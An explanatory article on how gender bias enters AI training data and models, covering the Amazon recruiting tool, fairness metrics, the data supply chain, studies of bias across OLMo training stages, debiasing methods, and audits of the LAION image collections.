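# Gender bias in AI training data, and who is responsible for detecting and correcting it

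## How gender bias gets into training data, and who handles that data

Gender bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic difference in how a dataset or a system represents or treats people by gender. Such a difference is not necessarily unfair or unlawful. To build most AI systems now in use, developers collect examples, such as records, texts, images or clicks, and a training program adjusts a model until its outputs follow the patterns in them. If women and men appear in those examples in unequal numbers or in stereotyped roles, the model can reproduce the pattern when it ranks job applicants, writes a medical note or generates a picture. Several organisations usually handle the data and the model before anyone uses the result, and each can detect and correct some of the bias.

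The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then abandoned. The source is Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon wrote programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés that applicants, mostly men, had sent to the company over ten years. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges.

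The models did not need applicants' gender as an input to favour men. They worked with about 50,000 terms from past résumés and gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as writing various kinds of code. They gave more weight to wording, favouring verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models could still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The company disbanded the team by early 2017.

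Retellings have exaggerated this story. *Multi-stakeholder guidelines on how to address gender bias in AI systems* (Munarini, 2025) says that the tool systematically deleted women's applications. Dastin reported that it gave them lower scores, and that recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. The case is therefore weak evidence that any particular woman lost a job. It is better evidence that a model learns whatever wording in a record went together with the outcome its developers trained it to predict. Dastin does not say what that outcome was. If it was who got hired, the models copied the choices of past recruiters. If it was resemblance to earlier applicants, the larger number of men among them could have been enough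 to produce the bias.

### Training data, sex and gender

In the simplest arrangement, each training example pairs a set of features, such as the words on a résumé or the pixels of a photograph, with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its answers come closer to the labels. Developers hold back some examples as a test set to see how the model does on cases outside its training. Large language models, which generate text, need no separate labels at first, because the next word of each text serves as the answer. Either way, the model picks up correlations, and the basic procedure doesn't distinguish those that reflect applicants' ability from those that reflect whom recruiters used to prefer.

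Many records about people have a column for sex or gender, which are different things. Sex refers to bodily characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender refers to identity, and to the roles and expectations that a society attaches to being a woman or a man. An "F" in a hospital file may record the sex on a birth certificate. On a web form, it is what the user chose, and in an image collection it may be an annotator's guess from hair and clothes. Ordinary text has no such column, so researchers often infer gender from pronouns and first names.

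Most datasets allow only two values for gender. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), for example, uses biographies that code gender as 0 for male and 1 for female. This coding leaves out non-binary people. It can also misclassify transgender and intersex people, whose recorded category may fit neither their body nor their identity. Nearly all existing figures compare women with men, so they cannot show how often a system fails people who belong to neither group. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in their own work, *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*.

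### The routes into the data

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", a common diagnosis, is too broad to help anyone fix the problem. They imagine two engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses smiles more often on women's faces. Her dataset has too few women, so collecting more pictures of them reduces the problem. The other has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it rates women low. Collecting more data on women changes nothing, because the labels come from human assessors who rate women lower, and every new example has the same fault.

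**Who is in the sample.** The smile detector is an invented example, but unequal samples are easy to find. Wang (2026), reporting for the Xinhua news agency, cited figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, that 79% of men and 74% of women used the internet in 2026. A year earlier, about 280 million more men than women were online (ITU, *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap*, 2025). These figures show who can write web text, but not whose text ends up in a training set or whom the text is about.

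Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw from, and matched the people named there to entries in Wikidata and Wikipedia. Of roughly 128,000 mentions per sample, about 21% were of women. The true share may be higher, because the method can only count people who have an entry, and Wikidata and Wikipedia contain more men.

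**Past decisions as labels.** The second engineer wanted to predict suitability but had only somebody's opinion of it. Developers make the same substitution of opinion for suitability whenever they train a model to predict who was "hired", "promoted" or "rated highly". Suresh and Guttag distinguish this from cases where the data is accurate but still undesirable for a model to follow. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that share, but whether it should is a question of values that better measurement can't settle.

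**Annotators' judgments.** Developers often pay people to label data, and these annotators disagree. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic labelled as sexist or not. Each dialect had three native speakers as annotators, two men and one woman, and the three disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator labelled 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because all nine annotators scored above 95% on clear-cut check items. The usual practice is to keep only the majority label, which on panels like these would discard the woman's label whenever she disagreed with both men.

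In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a study of how annotators rate toxic language, people who were not women rated content about women as more toxic than women did. Adding women to a panel would therefore not necessarily lead to more comments being marked as harmful. It is safer to conclude that the choice of annotators changes the labels, in a direction that has to be measured. Bazaid and Zubiaga kept every individual vote so that others can measure it. They also tested an alternative to the majority label, a "soft" label, where two votes out of three become a target of two-thirds. In their tests, soft labels brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but made them do somewhat worse on unanimous ones.

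A **proxy** is a feature that is not gender but is correlated with it, like Amazon's verbs. In a hypothetical example, a word appears on 30% of men's résumés and 10% of women's, and a model adds one star to each résumé that contains it. This raises men's average score by 0.3 stars and women's by 0.1, creating a gap of 0.2 even though the model has no column for gender. Deleting the word removes that gap but leaves any other correlated words in place. Deleting everything that correlates with gender may also remove features such as years of experience, which an employer can have good reason to consider.

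**Filtering.** Developers filter pornography, abuse and junk out of web data before training. These filters remove mentions of women and men at different rates, and the size and direction of the gap depend on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over their samples. A word list whose most frequent matches were sexual terms removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Classifiers that score text for toxicity also tended to remove more mentions of women, but by small margins, and always less than 1% of mentions. Filters for "quality", which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, removed more mentions of men, and on a much larger scale. The harshest removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women.

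OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reported the same effect in the company's own training data. When OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data for an image generator, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered pictures drew more men than women, while a model trained on the filtered ones drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected both that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the classifiers it used for filtering were biased.

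OpenAI corrected for this by weighting the pictures that remained. A second classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one. A picture with a probability of 0.8 was given a weight of four in training, because it was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered set (0.8 divided by 0.2). Weighting reduced the change in frequency of both words to about 1%, restoring the balance from before filtering along with any bias in the original data. OpenAI later loosened its sexual-content filters for DALL·E 3, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the disproportionate loss of images of women as part of the background to that change.

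Text that models write and clicks on what they recommend can become training data. If a job site shows an engineering vacancy mostly to men, most of the clicks will come from men, and a model trained on those clicks will rank men as the likelier audience. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) describes such feedback as one of four mechanisms that recur wherever AI systems make decisions about people.

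Experiments partly support that claim. Proskurina and colleagues trained a small language model five times in succession on biographies it had written, and measured the gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell to 13.5, but by then the model's accuracy had also fallen from 80% to 72%. Kattamuri and colleagues fed another small model's outputs back to it as prompts, without retraining it. On their main measure, stereotyping rose when it started low and fell when it started high, as if the model were returning to a level of its own. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose by 71% from the low start. Both experiments used models far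 smaller than commercial ones. They suggest that feedback can amplify bias, but they don't show that it always does.

Developers cannot predict how many women will appear in a model's output just from knowing how many are in its training data. When the output is more skewed than the data, researchers call this bias amplification. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for closer study of how models change during training, setting the share of women in the data to the desired share does not produce that share in the output, and no known training method does. Few studies follow a bias through every stage from data to finished model.

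### Two kinds of harm, and two ways of counting

Suresh and Guttag adopt a distinction between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm arises when a system withholds something of value from a group, such as jobs, care or credit. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group, whether by stereotype or omission, even if no one loses a job or loan. The Gender Equity Policy Institute gives examples of both. A US online lender's pricing model rated women as riskier borrowers than their repayments justified, and language models prompted for an "intelligent" person mostly produce men. The two kinds of harm can overlap, since a stereotyped description of a candidate may reach an employer.

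Allocative harm is the easier kind to measure, but it can be measured in more than one way. In an invented example, an employer has 100 female and 100 male applicants. Human assessors have rated each applicant as suitable or unsuitable, and a system that has not seen the ratings selects people for interview.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rated suitable | 40 | 60 |
| Suitable and selected | 32 | 48 |
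| Rated unsuitable | 60 | 40 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 6 | 4 |
| Selection rate | 38/100 = 38% | 52/100 = 52% |
| True positive rate (suitable people selected) | 32/40 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% |
| False positive rate (unsuitable people selected) | 6/60 = 10% | 4/40 = 10% |

The error rates are equal for women and men, but the selection rates are 14 percentage points apart. A suitable woman has the same 80% chance of being selected as a suitable man. If *s* is the share of a group that the assessors rated suitable, the group's selection rate is *s* times the true positive rate plus (1 − *s*) times the false positive rate. With equal error rates, the gap between the groups is the difference in *s* multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap disappears only if the groups have equal shares of suitable people, or if the system selects unsuitable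 people as often as suitable ones.

Suppose the employer now insists on selecting 45 people from each group. It adds seven suitable women whom the system had missed and drops seven men, starting with the four unsuitable ones. The selection rates are now equal, but the true positive rate has risen to 39/40, or 98%, for women and fallen to 45/60, or 75%, for men. Computer scientists call equal selection rates demographic parity and equal true positive rates equality of opportunity. In a case like this one, an employer has to choose between them.

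The choice depends largely on whether one trusts the ratings. Suppose the assessors were wrong about 20 of the women they rated unsuitable, so that 60 women were suitable, the same number as among the men. If the system selected those 20 at the same 10% rate as the others rated unsuitable, it picked two of them. It then selected 34 of the 60 suitable women, or 57%, compared with 80% of the suitable men. A test against the assessors' ratings would still find no gap in error rates. Selection rates do not depend on the ratings, which is a reason to check them too, though they cannot by themselves distinguish an unfair system from a real difference between the two groups of applicants. The choice also depends on context. Suresh and Guttag think that decisions independent of gender might make sense in hiring but would be inappropriate in medicine, where gender can affect what a patient's symptoms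 mean.

### Who handles the data

Amazon itself held the résumés, built the models and employed the recruiters who looked at the scores, so the people who found the fault could also edit the programs. Many systems now reach their users through a supply chain of separate firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues, to describe how a firm sees little of the chain beyond the partners it has contracts with.

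The dataset developer collects, filters, labels or publishes the data. It knows where the examples came from, what the filters removed and how each annotator voted, and it can change all three. It often does not know what others will build with the data. Information the developer discards is hard for others to recover later. For example, a buyer who receives only Bazaid and Zubiaga's majority labels could not tell a split vote from a unanimous one.

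The model builder trains or fine-tunes a model. European law calls the party that puts a model or system on the market its provider. The builder can compare versions of the model, reweight the data, continue training with examples of the behaviour it wants, and test the result by gender before release. OpenAI could measure the effect of its filters because it had the pictures from before and after filtering. Outsiders can seldom do this. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts. The builder does not, however, see the people on whom others will use the model.

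Other firms may come between a model's builder and its users, turning the general model into a product. Each can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's own words. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organisation sees only the prompts it added, though the others' prompts also change the output. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) argues that a firm's explanation of a decision is also less reliable when it cannot probe the underlying model as it would its own, because it must build on explanations from its suppliers.

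The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer, a council or a police force. Only the deployer sees the real applicants or patients and what happened to them. An employer that records gender can quickly calculate selection rates from its own files. Error rates are harder to calculate because the employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. A deployer can change the decision threshold, put a person in charge of the decision or stop using the product, but it usually cannot retrain the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that large business customers can exert real influence on model providers, while users in general see little of what happens upstream.

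Some faults go unnoticed when each party works alone. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers may withhold what they know about a risk, probably for commercial reasons, and a risk may also come from how components interact and stay hidden until somebody uses the whole system. A model that describes women slightly more warmly and men as slightly more decisive may do little harm in a drafting tool. But if an employer ranks candidates by those descriptions, the same difference can decide who gets an interview.

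Researchers, journalists, civil-society groups and equality bodies (public institutions that promote equal treatment and handle discrimination complaints) are outside the chain. They can carry out an external audit, a test by a party that neither built the system nor uses it. For example, a gender-swap test changes only the stated or implied gender in an input and compares the outputs. These groups rarely see the training data and cannot alter the model. Unlike the other parties, they have no product to protect, and they can publish their findings, complain or go to court.

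The people a system judges are the least able to see a gender gap in its results, because each knows only their own result and a gap shows up only when many are compared. Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, and other critics told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, since candidates might never know the employer had used it.

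## From web text to chatbot: the OLMo language models

To trace a gender bias from training data into a finished chatbot, researchers need the data, the model, and its checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training. Commercial developers rarely publish all three. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes all three for OLMo, its family of language models. It released the first OLMo with Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from which the model learned. Outsiders can count how often women appear in the data, compare that with what the model writes, and find the stage at which a difference arose.

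The institute trains each model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot, starting with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and answers. Direct preference optimisation then uses pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, to make the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Newer OLMo models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

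### Counting women and men in Dolma

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, looked up 220 occupations in Dolma. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 documents that mentioned it and counted the female words (such as "she") and male words (such as "he" or "husband") in the sentences that named it. Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words than male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

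In Dolma, 84.8% of the gendered words in sentences about homemakers are female and 15.2% are male. The stereotype score measures how far this split is from an even one by taking half the sum of each share's distance from 0.5: ½ × (|0.848 − 0.5| + |0.152 − 0.5|) = 0.348. With only two genders, this equals the distance between the female share and 0.5. The score runs from 0, for an even split, to 0.5, for an occupation that occurs with only one gender. It doesn't show which gender is more common, so an occupation with 84.8% male words would also score 0.348.

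Because the score uses an even split as its reference point, not the actual workforce, a corpus that contained exactly the real share of women among carpenters would get a high score for carpenters. But Dolma does not just mirror the labour market, since Thaler and colleagues found that women made up a smaller share in it than in US employment statistics.

They then had three versions of OLMo 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), write about the same occupations. These were the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Instruct, which had also gone through preference optimisation. They used 23 prompts per model and four settings for how the model picks its words, and generated 50 texts for each combination, over three million in total. They counted a text as female or male only if all its gendered words were of one gender, and discarded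 the rest.

| | Average stereotype score | Average change in women's share, compared with Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B base model | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

The base model amplified the bias in its data, with women appearing even less often in its texts than in Dolma. Some of this difference may come from how gender was counted. The Dolma figure includes every gendered word, while the model's figure includes only texts with words of a single gender, and dropping mixed texts can make a majority look larger. For example, if every text had two gendered words, each with an independent 40% chance of being female, women would make up only 31% of the remaining texts. The effect of dropping mixed texts is probably smaller in practice, since a real story about one person tends to repeat the same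 pronoun.

Post-training shifted the balance towards women. Dolma leans towards men and Instruct leans towards women in most occupations, but their average scores are the same, so a builder who looked only at the score would miss the change. Women's share rose by 52 points in science jobs but by only 10 in construction, from about 13% to about 23%.

The base model and the tuned models received different kinds of prompt, which weakens the comparison between them. The base model could not respond coherently to requests, so it received the opening of a sentence to continue, such as "The carpenter works". The tuned models were asked to describe a person in the occupation. Within each model, the choice of prompt made little difference to women's share, but no model received both kinds. Some of the gap could therefore come from asking for a description of a person.

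The tuning data only partly explain the shift. In the fine-tuning examples, 61% of the gendered words that occurred with occupations were male and 39% female, a more even split than in Dolma. In the preference data, the average gender imbalance was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so preference optimisation may have steered the model away from the more male-dominated answers. But installation and repair jobs do not fit this explanation. They occurred slightly more often with female words than with male ones in the fine-tuning examples (52% female), yet the fine-tuned model's share of women in these jobs was three percentage points lower than Dolma's.

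### More women, same stereotypes

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tested a later model, OLMo 3 7B, at four checkpoints: the base model and the versions after fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint the model wrote short life stories of fictional workers in 15 occupations, 19,200 stories in all. The prompts stated the worker's gender for half of the stories and left it open for the rest. A separate language model labelled the worker in each open-gender story as female, male or neither. To check the labelling, the researchers also ran it on the stories with a stated gender, where it matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

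When the prompt left gender open, post-training made a female worker much more likely. Relative to the base model, the odds ratios were 2.31 after fine-tuning, 2.77 after preference optimisation and 3.14 after reinforcement learning. Most of the change came with fine-tuning. Preference optimisation raised the odds by a further factor of about 1.2, and reinforcement learning by about 1.1. These later increases are much less certain than the initial jump because the confidence intervals of the three ratios overlap widely.

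Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the base model writes about a woman in 50% of its stories about an occupation, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 3.14 raises the odds to 3.14, which is a share of 3.14/4.14, or 76%. If the base model starts at 5%, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.165, and the share rises only to 14%.

This arithmetic helps to explain how the occupational stereotypes survived. Gadhia and colleagues also calculated odds ratios for each occupation relative to artists, which ranged from 0.006 for carpenters to 8.21 for secretaries. If half of the base model's artists are women, so are 0.6% of its carpenters and 89% of its secretaries. Multiplying all the odds by 3.14 raises these shares to 76% for artists and 96% for secretaries, but still less than 2% for carpenters. This calculation assumes that post-training has the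 same effect on the odds in every occupation, so it cannot show whether the order of the occupations changed. But the rates for individual occupations show that the jobs men dominate remained the least likely to go to a woman.

The fine-tuning data do not explain the jump. In about 2.1 million examples, Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words and 2,239,724 male ones, an odds ratio of 1.08, far below 2.31. The sentences that matter most for this test are those that mention occupations, and for most occupations those mentions are predominantly male. Some of the counted words are also ambiguous, such as "miss", which is often a verb. A simple count might overlook a smaller set of influential examples, such as requests for stories about invented characters, if those featured mostly women. The researchers did not look for such a set or audit the preference data.

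The base models also differed. OLMo 7B's base model wrote about women less often than their share of the US workforce in most occupations, while OLMo 3's wrote about them more often than that share in nearly all of the 84 occupations that the researchers considered before choosing their 15. The two models had different pre-training data, but they also received different prompts. The prompt for OLMo 3's base model introduced a life story in which the writer would fill in missing details such as name and gender, and it ended with the story's opening words. OLMo 7B's base model was given only the start of a sentence. Neither team gave both base models the same prompts, so the cause of the difference is unknown. Post-training raised the share of women in both models. For OLMo 7B, this at first brought the output closer to an even split, while for OLMo 3 it widened an existing gap with the labour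 statistics. Gadhia and colleagues use those statistics as a reference and do not suggest that a model should match them.

A model can write about more women and still describe women and men differently. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. Post-training made the stories about men considerably more varied but had much less effect on those about women. By the final checkpoint, the stories about women were less varied than those about men by about 0.49 standard deviations. This difference is a possible representational harm that would not be visible in a count of female characters.

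### A voice can override the data

Speech translation is another way to test whether models copy the gender frequencies in their data. The English sentence "I have become a student" does not reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use either "diventata", for a woman, or "diventato", for a man. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studied models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. The models were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form occurred in it. On average, the masculine form accounted for about 70% of occurrences.

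In the model that handled gender best, most feminine outputs were forms that occurred less often in the training data than their masculine counterparts. This was true of 87.8% of its feminine outputs in Spanish, 85.5% in French and 92.1% in Italian, so the model was not simply giving each word its usual gender. It could depart from the data because it also received the speaker's voice. It often relied on the sound of the word "I", which carries no gender in writing but does carry the speaker's vocal characteristics when spoken.

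The imbalance in the data still had an effect. When Conti and colleagues removed the audio, leaving the model only its knowledge of the target language, it gave masculine forms an average probability of 74% to 81%, depending on the language, which is more than their share of the data. The model seems to have learned that masculine forms are more common, and it needed evidence from the voice to write a feminine one. It got the gender right for 77% to 81% of the feminine terms and 91% to 94% of the masculine ones. Models with another design got only 39% to 50% of the feminine terms right. The researchers conclude that rebalancing the data may not be enough on its own. They do not recommend guessing gender from voices either, since that could harm people whose voices do not match the patterns a system associates with women or men.

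### Stereotypes appear early in training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, many of them from OLMo 2, the generation between the two models above. One test uses pairs of sentences in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 0.5 is neutral.

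The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion parameters, scored 0.569 on the 320 gender pairs before any training. Its score rose to 0.647 by the end of pre-training, dipped to about 0.61 in a short intermediate stage, and returned to 0.647 after fine-tuning. The finished model scored 0.656, a difference of three sentence pairs from the end of pre-training. Across all types of stereotype, most of the rise happened in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills. Sentence pairs with a stronger stereotyped association in the corpus tended to produce a stronger stereotyped preference in the model. Yahia and colleagues think models pick up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together, which is also how they learn to write fluently.

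This seems to conflict with the large effects of post-training on OLMo 3, but the tests measure different things. One measures how often a woman appears in a story, and the other measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. Post-training could greatly increase the number of women in stories without much changing the associations between gender and particular jobs or traits. The odds ratios for OLMo 3's carpenters and secretaries are consistent with this.

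### What a model builder can do

Whoever pre-trains the model can change its text sources, but the effect on bias is hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pre-training data. Leaving the discussion site Reddit out of a version of Dolma brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both of their stereotype tests, but it raised the race scores on one test and lowered them on the other. The same type of quality filter raised the overall stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points with one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 with another. Overall scores also varied by 3.9 points across ten copies of a small model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices in training. A builder therefore has to test each change on its own corpus, and should not conclude much from a small difference between two models.

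**Counterfactual data augmentation** adds copies of sentences with the gendered words swapped. For "The nurse finished her shift", the builder adds "The nurse finished his shift" and trains the model on both. If a builder did this for every sentence about homemakers, the female share would become 50% and the stereotype score would become 0.

But the swapped text can be unnatural, and training on it can make a model worse at language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GPT-2, a small, old language model. After training on ordinary swapped text, GPT-2 preferred a stereotype in 57.3% of cases, down from 63.2%, where 50% is neutral. It also preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one less often, in 69.6% of cases, down from 77.5%. The researchers then had a larger model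 rewrite the swapped sentences with more context, and removed the 30% for which GPT-2's predictions were most uncertain. After training on this version, GPT-2 preferred a stereotype in 56.1% of cases and a meaningful sentence in 75.3%.

The improvement depends on the test. On another set of sentence pairs, GPT-2 was almost neutral before any treatment, at 51.5%, which left little to correct. Parihar and colleagues treated only small models, and their method swapped only between female and male. They also applied it in fine-tuning, which is easier than applying it to the trillions of tokens in a pre-training corpus.

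Before training on preference data, a builder can count the gendered words in the accepted and rejected answers. Thaler and colleagues made this count after the data had been used. If the accepted answers are more stereotyped than the rejected ones, preference optimisation may strengthen the stereotype, so the builder can replace some of the pairs or have people judge them again. The trained model still needs checking, because OLMo 7B Instruct went well past an even split towards women in many occupations even though its accepted answers contained more male words than female ones.

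A gender-swap test of the finished model can show a difference in treatment, but not which stage of training produced it. Running the same test at each checkpoint helps identify the stage. For OLMo 3, it points to fine-tuning as the main source of the extra women, so a developer who wanted to change that would start with the fine-tuning examples. The prompts should be as similar as possible at every checkpoint, which is difficult when the base model cannot follow instructions.

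Some tests do not work on early checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues tried multiple-choice questions about stereotypes and found that two of the OLMo 2 models strongly preferred particular answer letters. The stereotyped answers were spread evenly over the letters, so a model that always chose B would appear almost unbiased. A builder who relied on that score could conclude that a model was unbiased when it had failed to answer the questions.

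### Whether debiasing removes a bias or hides it

An older objection, that debiasing can hide bias without removing it, applies to all these remedies. Before large language models, many language systems relied on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Researchers had developed ways to remove gender from the embeddings of words such as occupations, and their measurements showed a large reduction in bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two of these methods and argued that they mostly hid the bias. The distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and the gender information could be recovered from them. The methods had reduced bias under the definition they were designed around, but it was still detectable with a different measurement.

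Yahia and colleagues report something similar in models more recent than those embeddings. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, then added random noise to the word that named the group, such as "girl", to disrupt the cue for the stereotype. Next they restored the recorded activity at one point in the network and measured how much of the model's original preference between the two sentences returned. In three families of small models, including OLMo 2, activity from the base model restored the post-trained model's preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and vice versa. Post-training had left the internal basis of the stereotype largely intact.

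The parallel is limited because the post-training in these models was meant to make them useful assistants in general, while the methods that Gonen and Goldberg criticised were meant to remove gender bias. A targeted method might change more of the model's underlying associations. Yahia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. If they are right, an employer or software firm that adapts someone else's finished model can change how often it writes about women, but has little means of removing those associations.

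## Image collections scraped from the web: LAION and image generators

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Most companies keep their collections private, so much of what outsiders know about gender bias in such data comes from the collections of LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), a non-profit research organisation. LAION published about 400 million pairs in 2021 as LAION-400M and 5.85 billion in 2022 as LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, learned from parts of LAION-5B. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the LAION collections are still the most common open data for reproducing CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text.

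### How LAION collected the pairs

LAION's programs searched the code of web pages in the Common Crawl web archive for images with alt text, a description that site owners write for screen readers and search engines. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programs then downloaded each image, dropped image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, and removed duplicates.

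LAION then used CLIP to filter the remaining pairs. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to pictures and texts that belong together. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two lists are, is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they have nothing in common. For LAION-400M, LAION dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a cut-off it chose after people inspected examples. For LAION-5B, it lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report in *LAION-5B* that this step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

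The filter can introduce its own bias. If CLIP associates the word "engineer" with men, it may give a lower score to a picture of a woman with that caption, and more such pairs will fall below the cut-off. Nobody can now count how often this happened, because LAION did not save the pairs it rejected. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines the same kind of filter in DataComp, a similar collection whose developers kept the unfiltered pairs.

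LAION published image links and captions, not the images. It also ran a classifier for sexual content, but mostly used the results to tag image-caption pairs instead of removing them, so that users could decide what to exclude and researchers could study the rest.

### What the audits found

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed harmless words into LAION's search page for LAION-400M. "Latina", "aunty", "Asian" and even "big" and "small" brought up pictures from pornographic websites, some of which showed rape. The search page relied on CLIP, so the fault could have been in the search rather than the collection. To check, the researchers looked for words such as "porn" and "sex" in the captions and links. They found at least one such word in 28% of the 37,769 image-caption pairs with "Latina" in the caption, and in 34% of the 34,516 with "Desi", a word for South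 Asian people. LAION had tagged only 918 of those 10,658 "Latina" pairs as unsafe.

These percentages are rough. The word list included "hot", which a simple text match would also find in "photo" and "hotel", and the researchers did not do the same count for words that refer to men. The searches are better evidence. They show that the collection contained sexualised pictures of women and that searches for ordinary words returned them, but not how common those pictures were.

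Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that problems in a collection matter less as it grows in *Into the LAION's Den*. They ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It rated 0.298% of the captions from the smaller collection and 0.344% from the larger one as probably hateful, targeted at a group or aggressive. The difference is too large to be a sampling accident, but size may not be the cause, since LAION had also lowered the CLIP cut-off. The detector was trained on misogyny and racism together, so the figures do not show how much of the abuse was about women.

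The same audit found that LAION's sexual-content classifier missed hateful captions because it looked only at the picture. About 6% of the pictures it rated unsafe had a probably hateful caption, compared with 0.24% of those it rated safe. The lower rate would still amount to millions of pairs across the English collection. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women next to an inoffensive picture. Birhane and colleagues therefore recommended publishing scores for both the picture and the text.

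### What LAION changed

After the 2021 audit, LAION improved its tags for inappropriate content and applied them to LAION-5B, but left most of the tagged pairs in the collection. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended it for academic research only and advised against using it in deployed systems without carefully studying the resulting models' biases.

A different problem led LAION to withdraw the data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023) took its datasets offline the same day. Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the dataset's links and images with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 matches. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.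 A stricter edition, "research-safe", also leaves out about 176 million pairs, or 3% of the original, to remove most of the sexual images.

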